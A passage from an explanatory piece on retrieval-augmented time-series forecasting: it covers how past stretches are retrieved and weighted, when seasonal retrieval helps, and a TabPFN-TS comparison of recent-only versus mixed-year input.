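2. Compare this list with those of stored stretches from the past, and pick the *k* closest.
3. Take the values that followed each of those stretches.
4. Combine these continuations with the pretrained model's own summary of the context, using a small trained module that decides how much weight each one gets, and produce the forecast.

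Because the system also retrieves what happened next, it can include past data from a season that has not yet begun this year. At the end of October, the supplier's recent weeks resemble late October in earlier years, and the data that followed in those years includes the first cold days. But the cold arrives on a different date each year, so the search would also need to use the weather forecast to get the timing right. For the café, the first mornings of a new bridge closure could lead the system to retrieve records from three years ago, which a context of recent months would leave out.

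Cakiroglu and colleagues found that earlier cycles can be valuable when a model receives very few readings. Retrieval helps less when the recent context is already long. Spoek and colleagues tested the simplest retrieval rule, which picks the same time of year. They gave TabPFN-TS either the latest 12 weeks or the latest six weeks plus the corresponding six weeks from a year earlier. The error was 11.7% with recent data alone and 12.7% with the mixture. Both versions used the same number of weeks and the same kinds of input, so last year's six weeks were less useful than the recent six they replaced.

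Munich's growing network may account for much of this difference, because last year's records came from a smaller system. Scaling up the old demand to the network's current size might have made those records more useful. The test also replaced recent data with the old records instead of adding to it, although TabPFN-TS could have fit both in its input.
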